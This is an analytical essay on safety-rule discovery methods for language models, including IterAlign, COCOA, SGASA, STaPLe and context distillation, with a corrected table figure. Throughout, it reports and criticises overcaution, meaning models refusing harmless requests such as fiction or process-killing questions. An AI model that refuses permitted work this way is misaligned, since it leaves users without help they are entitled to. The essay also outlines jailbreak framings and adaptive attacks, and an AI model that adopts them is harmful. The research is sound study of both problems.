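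The choice of questions may also have helped. Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B gained most in harmlessness from hh-rlhf, and Chen and colleagues think this is partly because its red-team cases are the most similar to the test questions. If so, the gains were largest where it was easiest for the training to carry over to new cases.

Three annotators also judged whether the 13-billion-weight models gave satisfactory written answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The annotators agreed closely. The share of satisfactory answers rose from 7.5% to 10% for Llama-2, from 28.3% to 55.8% for Llama-2-chat, and from 29.2% to 44.2% for Vicuna. Each percentage is consistent with 120 ratings, which could be 40 answers each rated by three people.

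Llama-2-13B-chat's share of satisfactory answers nearly doubled, but its multiple-choice scores improved much less. It never gained more than one question on HHH Eval, and its accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA rose by at most 2.8 points. Fine-tuning may have improved how the model writes answers without changing which of two given answers it ranks higher.

### An overall score that doesn't add up

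The corrected entry in the table matters because a larger claim depends on it. Chen and colleagues give Llama-2-7B an overall score of 0.8140 after training with HarmfulQA. Its category scores were 0.6552 for harmlessness, 0.6949 for helpfulness, 0.6393 for honesty and 0.8140 for the mixed category. A weighted average can't equal its highest component when the others are lower, so the overall score must be wrong whatever the sizes of the categories. With the sizes that reproduce the other 23 overall scores, it should be

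$$\frac{38 + 41 + 39 + 35}{58 + 59 + 61 + 43} = \frac{153}{221} \approx 0.692$$

The printed figure is identical to the score for the mixed category, so somebody probably copied it into the wrong column.

Chen and colleagues use the wrong figure to claim that IterAlign took Llama-2-7B past Llama-2-7B-chat, which scored 0.7828. The corrected score is well below that. Llama-2-7B's best score was 0.7376, with hh-rlhf, still ten questions behind the chat version. The paper's claim that HarmfulQA works best for Llama-2 relies on the same wrong figure. After the correction, hh-rlhf works best at both model sizes.

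The similar claim about Vicuna-7B doesn't depend on this error. After IterAlign, Vicuna-7B scored 0.8145, seven more correct answers than Llama-2-7B-chat. But it had started 17 correct answers ahead of Llama-2-7B because of its earlier fine-tuning. IterAlign added 14 correct answers to Vicuna-7B's total, while Meta's training added 24 to Llama-2-7B's. After IterAlign, the larger Llama-2 was still 12 correct answers behind its chat version, and the larger Vicuna was 15 behind that chat version. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't always beat training on human feedback, but stress that it uses far less data.

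The preprint by Chen and colleagues has a single version, from March 2024, and the conference's online record for their paper lists no correction.

### Were the discovered rules necessary?

Even without the error, these results don't show that the rules caused the gains. Chen and colleagues compare each model before and after the whole procedure, which includes finding bad answers, writing rules, revising the answers and fine-tuning on the revisions. A model might improve just as much if the prompt told it to make its bad answers safer but gave it no rules.

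Separating these effects would require at least two more versions of each model. Let $\theta_0$ be the original model, $\theta_N$ one fine-tuned on answers revised without rules, $\theta_G$ one fine-tuned on answers revised with a fixed generic list, and $\theta_D$ the model from IterAlign. If $H$ is a test score, then

$$H(\theta_D) - H(\theta_0) = \big[H(\theta_D) - H(\theta_G)\big] + \big[H(\theta_G) - H(\theta_N)\big] + \big[H(\theta_N) - H(\theta_0)\big]$$

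The first bracket is the benefit of discovering rules from failures instead of using a standard list, the second is the benefit of having a list at all, and the third is the benefit of revision and fine-tuning. IterAlign's experiments measure only the total.

Some evidence suggests the third bracket could be large. Bai and colleagues found that their large models revised answers about as well without criticizing them first. Llama-2-7B's score on multiple-choice TruthfulQA rose from 37.3% to 52.9% after training with hh-rlhf, although rules against violence and illegal activity have little to do with the common misconceptions TruthfulQA tests. Llama-2-7B had never been trained as an assistant, so fine-tuning on any reasonable set of answers might have helped it. The score of Llama-2-7B-chat, which had already been trained as an assistant, fell slightly with two of the three collections.

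Chen and colleagues say they didn't compare IterAlign with Constitutional AI because they knew of no open-source implementation. But they could have put Bai and colleagues' handwritten principles into their own loop in place of GPT-4's rules. That would have taken little more than another training run and would have tested the main claim, that rules drawn from a model's own failures are better than a list written in advance.

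*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for a tool that uses a language model to analyse safety hazards. A generic list of principles for Claude had no measurable effect on the average safety score (1.05, compared with 1.03 without rules), but 21 principles written for the tool raised it to 1.85. The rules were in the prompt and the task was unusual, but the result is a reason to doubt that the broad rules from iteration 0 contributed much.

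Revision can reduce violations even when the model already has the rules. Tests of *Reflect*, a 2026 method for following a constitution (unrelated to the *ReFlect* experiments on fixed-interval reflection), compared answers written with the rules in the prompt to answers that the model also criticized and revised. For a GPT model on one set of safety questions, revision raised the average score by less than 0.01 on a five-point scale but cut the rate of clear violations by more than half. The average hardly changed because clear violations were already rare. An overall score like the one from HHH Eval could miss a similar change.

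It could also miss over-refusal, which Chen and colleagues didn't test for. The helpfulness questions don't measure it, because the model only picks the more helpful of two finished answers and never has to write one. A model could answer all 59 correctly and still refuse to explain how to kill a computer process.

### Filtering the rules and repairing the judge

*Governance in Motion* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes COCOA, a closer successor to IterAlign. COCOA starts with an empty constitution and learns from 16,000 of the hh-rlhf red-team prompts, with Qwen2-7B-Instruct as the target model. A judging model checks each answer. If an answer fails, the judging model adds a specific rule under an existing heading, such as protecting privacy, or creates a new heading. The target model then revises its answer. COCOA keeps the new rule and trains on the revised answer only if the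 revision passes.

COCOA also merges similar rules when the list gets too long and uses a small retrieval model to select the relevant ones for each question, while IterAlign does neither. After this stage, COCOA uses reinforcement learning, in which a judging model scores answers against the selected rules.

In IterAlign, GPT-3.5-turbo found no bad answers left after revision, so the test for new rules would have kept every entry, including the comment from iteration 37. A better test would be to give the model the rule on similar questions it had also failed and compare the results with revisions made without a rule.

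The full system, with both stages and the rules in the prompt, raised the target model's StrongReject score from 0.741 to 0.935, where higher scores mean better resistance to jailbreaks. Fine-tuning on revised answers, the stage that most resembles IterAlign, contributed little by itself. With no rules in the prompt at test time, it raised the StrongReject score to 0.772 and the HHH Eval score from 84.2% to 85.1%, a gain of two questions out of 221.

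Huang and colleagues also come closer than IterAlign to isolating the effect of the rules. In one run, a judging model rewarded answers without using the constitution. Accuracy on SafeRLHF, another safety test, rose by 6.56 points, compared with 7.43 for COCOA, so most of the gain didn't require the discovered rules. On StrongReject, the gain was 0.052 without the constitution and 0.093 for COCOA, but the second figure is uncertain because the paper elsewhere reports 0.153 for a model with the same SafeRLHF gain. The two runs may also have differed in more than the rules, because the paper names GPT-4o-mini as the judge for reinforcement learning in one place and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in another.

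When Huang and colleagues put the rules in four other models' prompts, each model's average score on HHH Eval rose, by 0.9 to 2.7 points. Results were mixed on BBQ, a test of social bias. Some BBQ questions don't give enough information to answer, and the right response is to say so. On these, Gemma2-9B improved from 96.9% to 98.2%, but on questions that do give enough information it fell from 88.8% to 76.2%. The rules probably made it reluctant to draw conclusions about people even when the text supported them. COCOA also made its own target model refuse more harmless requests.

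*ARES* changes a different part of the loop, the model that scores answers. It finds harmful answers that the scoring model fails to penalize, fine-tunes that model to detect them, and then uses it to train the target model. IterAlign doesn't address this problem, since better rules can't correct failures that the scoring model misses. *ARES* reports a large improvement in safety without a rise in over-refusal.

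IterAlign also keeps the same red-team collection and training method throughout a run. *ReSI* (2026) chooses both again in each round, along with the mix of training data. If a model has learned to handle every attack in one collection, new attacks may reveal more failures than repeating the old ones.

*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) addresses a different limitation, that training on particular rules may not help a model follow new ones. It reports that its method did better than Constitutional AI on principles not used in training, in tests on the open model Olmo-3-7B. This could let a system that continually discovers rules add new ones without fine-tuning the model again each time.

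A model can also look for remedies without writing a constitution. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had automated researchers propose training methods and data to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and susceptibility to jailbreaks. The best methods reduced the targeted failures and also worked on a held-out benchmark, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. As a human baseline, 28 experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours on the problem. The rules IterAlign discovered had no comparable baseline, human or automated.

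## Writing safety rules without refusing too much

IterAlign gave its rule writer only harmful answers, so the rule writer had no evidence of when a rule was too strict. A loop built this way drifts towards refusal, because each round of red teaming adds or tightens rules to stop harmful answers but never loosens a rule that makes the model refuse harmless requests. An instruction to refuse everything would end the loop, because the testers would find no more failures.

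Even rules that each do little damage can add up. Suppose a prompt contains $n$ rules, each of which wrongly blocks a share $q$ of harmless requests, and the model refuses whenever at least one rule applies. If the rules make their mistakes independently, the share of harmless requests blocked is

$$B = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

With 50 rules that each block 1%, $B$ is about 39% if the rules are independent. It would be only 1% if all 50 rules blocked the same requests, and 50% if no two blocked the same request. Real rules probably overlap a good deal, because rules written from similar attacks tend to be triggered by similar words.

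Retrieving a few rules for each request should help. With five rules in the prompt instead of 50, the formula gives about 5%. But retrieval selects the rules that most resemble the request, and those are the most likely to misfire on a harmless request that looks like a harmful one.

### Training on refusals alone

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, measured how training on one-sided examples affects a model. They wanted Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer ordinary questions about politics. In one experiment, they trained it only on refusals of manipulative requests.

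On new requests of the same kind, the refusal rate rose from 9.47% to 84.75%. The training also carried over to other subjects. On three general tests of harmful requests, the average share of unsafe answers fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But the model also refused many more harmless questions, which those tests don't measure. On a set of 250 harmless questions, refusals rose from five (2%) to 185 (74%).

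These were training examples rather than written rules. An instruction in the prompt has a milder effect in the same direction, as Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found in *XSTest* with an early Mistral model. Without a safety instruction, the model fully refused 0.8% of harmless questions and 23.5% of unsafe ones. With Mistral's short recommended guardrail instruction, it fully refused 9.6% and 87.5%. Most developers would accept that tradeoff. But the instruction worked unevenly, since the model now refused to justify discrimination against several groups but still justified it against trans and disabled people.

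Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless questions with its original safety instruction and 14% without it. It didn't fully comply with any of the unsafe questions in either case. On this test, the instruction caused about 60 more refusals of harmless questions and prevented no full answers to unsafe ones, although it might have helped with harder unsafe questions.

### Two tests of over-refusal

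The harmless questions in these experiments come from XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues wrote by hand. It has 250 safe questions, 25 of each of ten types. Some use a dangerous word in a harmless sense, such as one asking where to buy a can of coke. Others ask about violence in a video game, the definition of a crime, a historical atrocity or the private details of a fictional character. The test also has 200 unsafe questions, most of which change a safe one as little as possible, for example by asking how to kill a person instead of a computer process. The unsafe questions reveal when a model does well on the safe ones by answering everything.

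Röttger and colleagues attribute most wrongful refusals to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to certain words rather than to the meaning of the sentence. Llama 2 with its safety instruction refused 24 of the 25 questions set in a safe context such as a game, often after recognizing that the context was a game. A rule written from examples can easily cause the same mistake, because a rule writer that has seen ten harmful requests containing "kill" might well write a rule about killing.

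XSTest can reveal specific weaknesses, but a good result doesn't guarantee much, because the questions are single English sentences and newer models answer nearly all of them. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) therefore built a much larger test, *OR-Bench*, automatically. They had a model with few safety restrictions write harmful prompts in ten categories and rewrite each one as five harmless prompts that might still trigger a refusal. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. The test contains about 80,000 harmless prompts, including a subset of about 1,000 hard ones, and 600 toxic prompts to catch models that answer everything.

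The hard subset consists of prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models refused. Cui, Chiang and colleagues point out that refusal rates on it are therefore much higher than in normal use. Claude 3 Opus refused 91% of these prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 44%, and Llama-3.1-70B 3%.

Some of the refusals may also have been correct. In a check against human labels, the voting models labeled 16% of the harmful prompts as safe. Cui, Chiang and colleagues calculate from this that up to about 1.8% of the prompts they kept could be harmful. At that upper limit, a collection of 80,000 would include more than 1,400 harmful prompts, which is more than the total number of prompts in the hard subset. Any harmful prompts that were kept would tend to end up in that subset, because models are more likely to refuse them.

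### Does safety require over-refusal?

Cui, Chiang and colleagues found that, across 32 models, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Adding an instruction to be both helpful and safe made four models refuse more of both. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected around 35% more of the toxic prompts and 55% more of the harmless ones, while Mistral's large model rejected around 20% more of the toxic prompts and 10% more of the harmless ones.

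A more recent audit seems to contradict this. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation ($r = -0.032$) between how often they refused harmless prompts and how often they gave harmful answers. On OR-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of the harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.16% of the toxic ones. Airavata, a model developed in India, refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts but still gave harmful answers to 11.70% of the toxic ones.

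Airavata strongly influences the result. Among 18 of the other models, including every version of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek in the audit, the correlation in the published OR-Bench scores is about −0.4. That suggests a modest trade-off, though with so few models it could be chance.

The two studies also define safety differently. Cui, Chiang and colleagues measure both safety and over-refusal by counting refusals, so a model that refuses readily will score high on both almost by definition. Al Hasan and Biswas count a reply to a toxic prompt as safe if it contains nothing harmful, even if the model didn't refuse. A reply that corrects a hateful premise instead of declining to discuss it would therefore count as safe only under their definition.

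Measuring harm is also harder than measuring refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas had two models judge the replies. Across the 21 models tested, the judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990, but their rates of harmful answers correlated at only 0.356. On one test, the first judge found harmful answers in 0.11% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies and the second found them in 1.12%. This noise would hide part of any real trade-off. A rule writer that relies on one judge to find harmful answers also gets much less reliable information about missed harm than it could get about wrongful refusals. One-sided loops leave out the information about wrongful refusals.

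So a developer can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other by the same amount, but this doesn't happen automatically. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that most models it examined refused noticeably more harmless requests after safety training, and that its own method still causes some over-refusal. The test used 500 ordinary harmless requests, which are easier to judge correctly than harmless requests written to look dangerous.

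### Pairs on either side of the line

López-Ávila and colleagues reduced over-refusal by pairing each harmful training request with a harmless one. A model wrote the harmless request on the same topic, changing only what the person wanted. For example, a request for a message to manipulate a group of voters might be paired with a question about how that group voted. The training taught the model to refuse the harmful requests and penalized it for moving away from its original behaviour on the harmless ones.

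In a test on 1,539 new pairs, adding about 5,000 harmless counterparts to the training data reduced the refusal rate from 32.94% to 4.16% for harmless requests and from 91.88% to 87.72% for harmful ones. The model therefore refused 443 fewer harmless requests and 64 fewer harmful ones.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on where the model is used. López-Ávila and colleagues say it is up to whoever deploys the model to draw the line between manipulation and legitimate political information. A public information service might accept those figures, while a company worried about election interference might not. Röttger and colleagues likewise consider some over-refusal reasonable in return for a large gain in safety.

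The source of the harmless answers also mattered. When trained on answers it had written itself, the model refused 5.20% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 15.20% when the answers came from elsewhere, but it gave unsafe answers slightly more often. The two sets of answers also differed in whether a program had checked them, so the source may not explain the whole improvement.

All of this concerns one topic and mostly one model, and none of it involved writing rules. But the same idea applies to induced rules. A rule writer that sees a harmful request next to a harmless one on the same topic can't separate them by topic, so it has to find another difference.

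### A guideline revised from two kinds of error

SGASA (Synthesized Guideline-based Adaptive Safety Alignment) puts this into the rule-writing loop. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Defense*, introduced it in November 2025 and revised it substantially in 2026. They assume that a new kind of attack has just appeared and that the developers have only a handful of examples. One model does most of the work:

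1. The developers supply a few harmful prompts of the new kind and a few harmless ones that look similar. The first version of the method used five of each. These are the seeds.
2. The model reads the seeds and drafts a guideline that explains how to tell the two kinds apart and how to respond to each.
3. The model answers prompts with the guideline in place. It then revises the guideline using both the attacks it missed and the harmless prompts it refused. It does this four times.
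4. The model scores the resulting guidelines itself, and the system keeps the one with the highest score.
5. The model writes many more prompts like the seeds and answers them with the guideline in its prompt. The system trains the model on the acceptable answers with the guideline removed.

If $G_k$ is the guideline after $k$ revisions, $H_k$ the harmful prompts it failed to stop and $B_k$ the harmless prompts it wrongly blocked, then each revision is

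$$G_{k+1} = W(G_k,\, H_k,\, B_k)$$

where $W$ is the rule writer. With $B_k$ included, an instruction to refuse everything no longer ends the loop, because every harmless seed would come back as an error.

Wang and colleagues found that the guidelines didn't improve steadily, and a later version could do worse than an earlier one. This might happen because a change that fixes the latest error can bring back an older one. Suppose a draft tells the model to refuse any story that contains a crime. It blocks a detective story, so the model adds an exception for fiction. The exception then lets through a request for harmful instructions presented as a scene in a novel, so the model narrows the exception and may block the detective story again.

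That is why there is a selection step, which can go back to an earlier guideline. Selecting by self-score needs no human ratings, but the model that wrote the guideline also decides whether it is good. A model that misunderstands the line between harmful and harmless fiction might write a bad guideline, apply it as intended and then give it a high score. With only a few seeds, the scores also depend heavily on chance. If there are five harmless seeds, changing the response to one of them can move the error rate on harmless seeds by 20 percentage points.

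### Results with the guideline in the prompt

The main test uses WildJailbreak, a public collection of disguised harmful requests and harmless requests written in a similar style. The published scores are consistent with 210 prompts of each kind. A judging model classifies each reply to a harmful prompt as safe or unsafe, and each reply to a harmless one as an unnecessary refusal or not. The overall score is the average of the two success rates, so both kinds of error lower it equally.

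Without a guideline, Qwen3-8B scored 0.726 overall. It answered 0.967 of the harmless prompts but replied safely to only 0.486 of the harmful ones. With its own guideline in the prompt, it scored 0.960 overall and still answered 0.962 of the harmless prompts. Unsafe replies fell from 108 to nine, while wrongful refusals rose from seven to eight. This is a very good result for a written safety rule, and much better than the earlier trade-off between unsafe replies and wrongful refusals would suggest.

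This didn't hold for the smaller Qwen3-4B, which scored 0.776 with the guideline it wrote itself and 0.860 with a fixed policy based on OpenAI's published usage rules. If this test also had 420 prompts, the model handled about 35 more of them correctly with the fixed policy. A developer with a small model would have done better to copy an existing policy than to run the loop.

IterAlign lacked this comparison. The 4B result also shows that the small model could follow a reasonable policy when it had one, so much of its trouble must have come from writing the guideline.

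Wang and colleagues separately tested how well models of three sizes write guidelines and how well they follow them. The 8B model wrote the best guidelines, better even than the 14B model's, but the ability to follow a guideline improved steadily with size. A developer who wants to use the 14B model might therefore do best to give it the 8B model's guideline.

### Why fiction is difficult

The guidelines differed in how they treated fiction. Attackers often present a harmful request as part of a story, but ordinary users also ask for stories all the time. A guideline that allows requests because they are set in fiction lets harmful material through, while one that treats fiction as a warning sign makes the model refuse to help novelists.

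Wang and colleagues associate higher scores with rules that base the verdict on a request's content, regardless of its setting. They found the 8B model's guidelines strongest, and by their account, a fictional setting affected the verdict too much under the 4B and 14B models' guidelines. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparing whole guidelines from a few models, and those guidelines probably differed in other ways too. Replacing only the part about fiction in a weak guideline and retesting it would show whether that part made the difference.

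In one example from the trained 8B models, a user asks for film dialogue in which a character persuades a teenager to take drugs. The original model's reasoning mentioned that someone could misuse the dialogue, but the model wrote it anyway. Both trained versions refused, one on the grounds that "creating fictional scenarios could unintentionally reinforce dangerous messages". That reason is far too broad, since it would rule out most crime novels, but a judge that scores only safety would count the refusal as a success.

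The second request is for a whimsical farewell between a character and a friendly creature with tentacles, and it states that their embrace is consensual. After supervised fine-tuning, the model reasoned that the user had emphasized consent and that it should write the scene, but then it refused. The version with additional preference training reached the same conclusion and wrote the scene. So a model can work out the right decision from what it has learned and still fail to act on it.

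### Training the guideline into the model

SGASA's training selects answers of both kinds. For harmful prompts, the first version of the method keeps only refusals. For harmless prompts, the model scores several of its own answers and the system keeps the best. After supervised fine-tuning on these, the system builds pairs for preference training. If $y^+$ is the preferred reply to prompt $x$ and $y^-$ the rejected one, the training minimizes

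$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained gives a reply, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for the model before this stage, $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to give the preferred reply and less likely to give the rejected one. A refusal is the preferred reply to a harmful prompt and the rejected reply to a harmless one, so the same loss penalizes both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals.

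The table shows what happened to Qwen3-8B on the WildJailbreak test, with the published rates converted to numbers of prompts.

| Qwen3-8B | Unsafe replies to 210 harmful prompts | Refusals of 210 harmless prompts | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 108 | 7 | 0.726 |
| Guideline in the prompt | 9 | 8 | 0.960 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no guideline | 21 | 35 | 0.867 |
| With preference training added | 26 | 33 | 0.860 |

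Training kept most of the guideline's safety gain but not its low rate of wrongful refusals. The share of harmless prompts answered fell from 96.2% to 83.3% after supervised fine-tuning, so wrongful refusals more than quadrupled. In the 14B model, supervised fine-tuning likewise cut unsafe replies from 100 to 12 but raised wrongful refusals from eight to 40. Preference training changed little on this test. It corrected two wrongful refusals in each model and added five unsafe replies from the 8B model.

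In the first version of the paper, which used two older reasoning models, Wang and colleagues reported that training generally worked better than putting the guideline in the prompt. The result may have reversed because the newer models follow written instructions better or because the method changed. Either way, the earlier result may not hold for a new model.

XSTest would have shown almost none of the increase in refusals, because the trained models still answered at least 95% of its harmless questions. The extra refusals were concentrated on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, which look more like attacks. A developer who checks a new safety rule only on XSTest could conclude that it doesn't cause needless refusals.

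The trained models also became safer against attacks from outside WildJailbreak, the only source of their training data. MaliciousEducator, for example, tests models with dangerous requests presented as teaching material. The original 8B model replied safely to three of the 45 harmful prompts, while the model trained with supervised fine-tuning replied safely to 35. The fine-tuned model wrongly refused only one of the 45 harmless prompts. With so few prompts, a single reply changes a rate by more than two percentage points, but the improvement in safety is too large to be chance.

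### More examples, more refusals

Wang and colleagues trained 8B and 14B models on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. As they added examples, the share of safe replies to harmful prompts rose from 0.629 to 0.981 for the 8B model and from 0.671 to 0.990 for the 14B model. But beyond 150 to 200 examples of each kind, the models also began to refuse many more harmless prompts, despite the equal mix. The 8B model scored best overall with 200 examples of each kind, and the 14B model with 150.

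This may be because refusals are short and nearly identical, while useful answers all differ. A model trained on hundreds of refusals may learn to refuse before it learns when it should. If so, adding harmless examples at the same rate as harmful ones can't fully prevent the drift toward refusing too much. Developers also have to stop training in time, which requires a validation set with difficult examples of both harmful and harmless requests.

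The way SGASA selects its training data may add to the problem. For harmful prompts, it keeps only refusals and discards other safe replies, such as one that withholds details but points a distressed person to help. As a result, the model isn't trained on the kind of non-evasive answer that Bai and colleagues wanted from Constitutional AI. Cui, Chiang and colleagues call refusal a "false binary" for this reason.

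The first version detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "sorry" and "cannot assist". Röttger and colleagues tried a similar search, which counted a sympathetic answer about a dead hamster as a refusal because "sorry" appeared at the start of the answer. A mistake like this could lead SGASA to treat a kind answer as a failure.

Selection also removes the hardest prompts. Most of the roughly 5,000 prompts that the first version generated never entered the training set, many because the model didn't produce an acceptable reply. López-Ávila and colleagues measured a similar loss. A single attempt to get a refusal failed for 8,009 harmful prompts, almost 20% of the total, but repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced this to 79. The prompts that fail at first are presumably those the model is worst at recognizing, so discarding them removes the examples it most needs to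 practice on.

### Attackers who adapt

All these tests use a fixed set of prompts, while real attackers change theirs. Wang and colleagues therefore ran two automated attacks that adjusted their prompts to each model. Each attack covered 100 harmful behaviours, with about 12 attempts per behaviour.

The attacks succeeded in 76% and 84% of cases against the original 8B model, and in 54% and 82% against the original 14B model. Training lowered all four rates, but against whichever trained version resisted better, the attacks still succeeded in 46% and 58% of cases for the 8B model, and in 28% and 58% for the 14B model. An attacker who made more than twelve attempts would probably succeed more often.

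On WildJailbreak, the fixed test, the two trained versions of the 14B model were equally safe, with 12 unsafe replies each. But one of the adaptive attacks succeeded 28% of the time against the version with only supervised fine-tuning and 51% of the time against the version with additional preference training, barely less than the 54% for the original model.

Wang and colleagues suggest updating the guideline as attacks change. Each successful attack would supply a new harmful seed with no extra effort. Harmless seeds don't arrive this way, because when the model refuses an ordinary request, the user often leaves or rephrases it. Unless someone writes or collects a similar harmless prompt for each new attack, later revisions will again be based mostly on harmful requests the model failed to refuse.

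## Keeping rules in the prompt or training them into the model

SGASA's 8B model refused far more harmless prompts after fine-tuning replaced the guideline in its prompt, even though it learned from answers it had written while following that guideline. How much of a guideline's effect remains after fine-tuning depends partly on what the model is trained to copy.

### Copying a prompted model

Context distillation trains a model to behave the same way without a prompt as it does with one. The teacher is the model with rules $R$ in its prompt, and the student is the same model without them. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) introduced the method with a prompt of fourteen example conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell et al., 2022) presented it as a general way to learn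 from examples, step-by-step reasoning and abstract statements, which include induced rules.

Fine-tuning a model on the text of its rules would have a different effect from putting the rules in its prompt. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt predicts 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on the list doesn't, because it has only learned that such lists are common. Similarly, a model fine-tuned on a list of rules might become better at writing rules than at following them.

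The training instead compares the probabilities that teacher and student give to each possible answer. If these are $P(y)$ and $Q(y)$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The fraction is how many times likelier the teacher is to give an answer than the student, and the sum averages its logarithm over the teacher's answers. The result is zero if the two always agree on the probabilities and positive otherwise. With $p_0$ for the original model and $p_\theta$ for the student, context distillation minimizes the average divergence over many inputs $x$:

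$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid R, x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose a request has only two possible answers, a refusal and some help, and the teacher refuses 90% of the time.

| Student's chance of refusing | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.794 |
| 80% | 0.037 |
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.144 |

The first value is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.7)$. If a student refuses 99% of the time, it has exceeded the 90% target, and training on this loss lowers its refusal rate. SGASA fine-tunes only on refusals for harmful prompts, so its target on those prompts is 100% and its loss there never favors fewer refusals. That may be one reason its trained models refused more than the prompted ones.

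Distillation is also limited by its objective, which is lowest when the student matches the teacher's behaviour. If the teacher's prompt contains a bad rule, the student learns to follow it too.

### What gets lost

Askell and colleagues found that distillation reduced toxic output about as much as the prompt did. People who talked to both the prompted and the distilled model preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time, which the researchers call weak evidence that distillation makes the model slightly worse. Their models date from 2021, and the prompt conveyed a general manner rather than precise rules.

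In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student now writes the training answers without seeing the context, and the teacher, which does see it, supplies the probabilities for comparison. The method also reverses the divergence to $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{teacher}})$. This matters for safety rules because the reversed version penalizes the student much more for doing something the teacher almost never does. For example, if the teacher would give a harmful answer 0.1% of the time and the student gives it half the time, the original divergence is 0.69 and the reversed one is 2.76.

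*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) measures the loss in a related setting. A model that scores answers receives an expert grader's comments in its prompt and writes its own gradings. The researchers remove gradings that mention the comments, then train the model on the rest without the comments in its prompt. Training recovered about 80% of the performance gap, and the written comments alone worked as well as the grader's full reasoning and scores. But the researchers stopped training early when it became unstable, and comments on single answers are not general rules. SGASA's results remain the closest measurement for safety rules written from failures.

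### STaPLe

STaPLe (Self-Taught Principle Learning) trains a model to name a principle and then follow it. It doesn't start from a finished list. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2025), in *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement*, give the model a question and a reference answer, usually one that people or another model preferred, and proceed as follows:

1. The model answers the question. If its wording is already close enough to the reference, there is nothing to improve.
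2. Otherwise the model sees the reference and proposes 16 principles that might move its answer towards it.
3. For each principle, the model criticizes its first answer and rewrites it, this time without seeing the reference.
4. A program picks the rewrite closest to the reference and keeps it only if it is closer than the first answer.
5. Fine-tuning teaches the model to produce the whole sequence: first answer, principle, rewrite.

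The program measures failure by how far an answer is from a better one. It uses Rouge-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. Rouge-L is a crude standard for advice such as "be empathetic", but scores barely changed when a judging model compared the answers instead.

The researchers ran four rounds on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using 50,000 questions in the first round and 10,000 new ones in each later round. The questions came from HotpotQA and from datasets on harmlessness, general instructions and summarization. The table gives AlpacaEval scores, the percentage of questions on which a judging model preferred the tested model's answer over a fixed reference model's.

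| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 4, clustered | Round 4, principles left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.9 | 32.2 | 34.4 | 35.6 | 33.4 | 34.9 | 31.8 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 30.2 | 36.7 | 38.9 | 39.8 | 38.4 | 38.8 | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.4 | 37.3 | 39.4 | 39.8 | 40.2 | 39.9 | 37.8 |

Llama and Granite peaked in the third round, while Qwen was still improving slowly in the fourth. On MT-Bench, a ten-point test of two-turn conversations, the best gains were between 0.23 and 0.41 points. Some of the levelling off may be because the later rounds were smaller, with about 6,000 training examples each instead of 24,000 to 31,000.

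The last column gives results for training the model on the rewrites without the principles. By the fourth round, this version had two thirds to three quarters of STaPLe's gain. Training directly on the reference answers gave no gain, so the model evidently learned more from its own improved answers than from better ones in someone else's style. The experiment lacks a control that samples 16 rewrites with no principle and keeps the closest, which would separate the value of the principles from the value of having 16 tries.

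Ramji and colleagues also report gains of 19 to 23 points on IFEval. IFEval normally uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit, but here a judging model picked which of two answers better showed the principle that STaPLe had named. It used that principle even when judging the version trained without principles. This clearly favors STaPLe, because its own principles are the criterion.

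### From thousands of principles to a few dozen

The search produces thousands of different principles. To get a constitution that a person can read, the researchers group principles with similar embeddings and replace each one with the most central member of its group. The final lists have 29 entries for Llama, 35 for Granite and 49 for Qwen, about half as many as the lists from the first round.

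Clustering caused almost no loss in performance. In the fourth round it changed the AlpacaEval scores by +1.5, +0.4 and −0.3 points, and it reduced the late decline in Llama and Granite. But it replaces the principle in each training example while keeping the rewrite, which the model wrote for the original principle. If a model does just as well when trained on these relabelled examples, the exact wording of the principle probably doesn't matter much.

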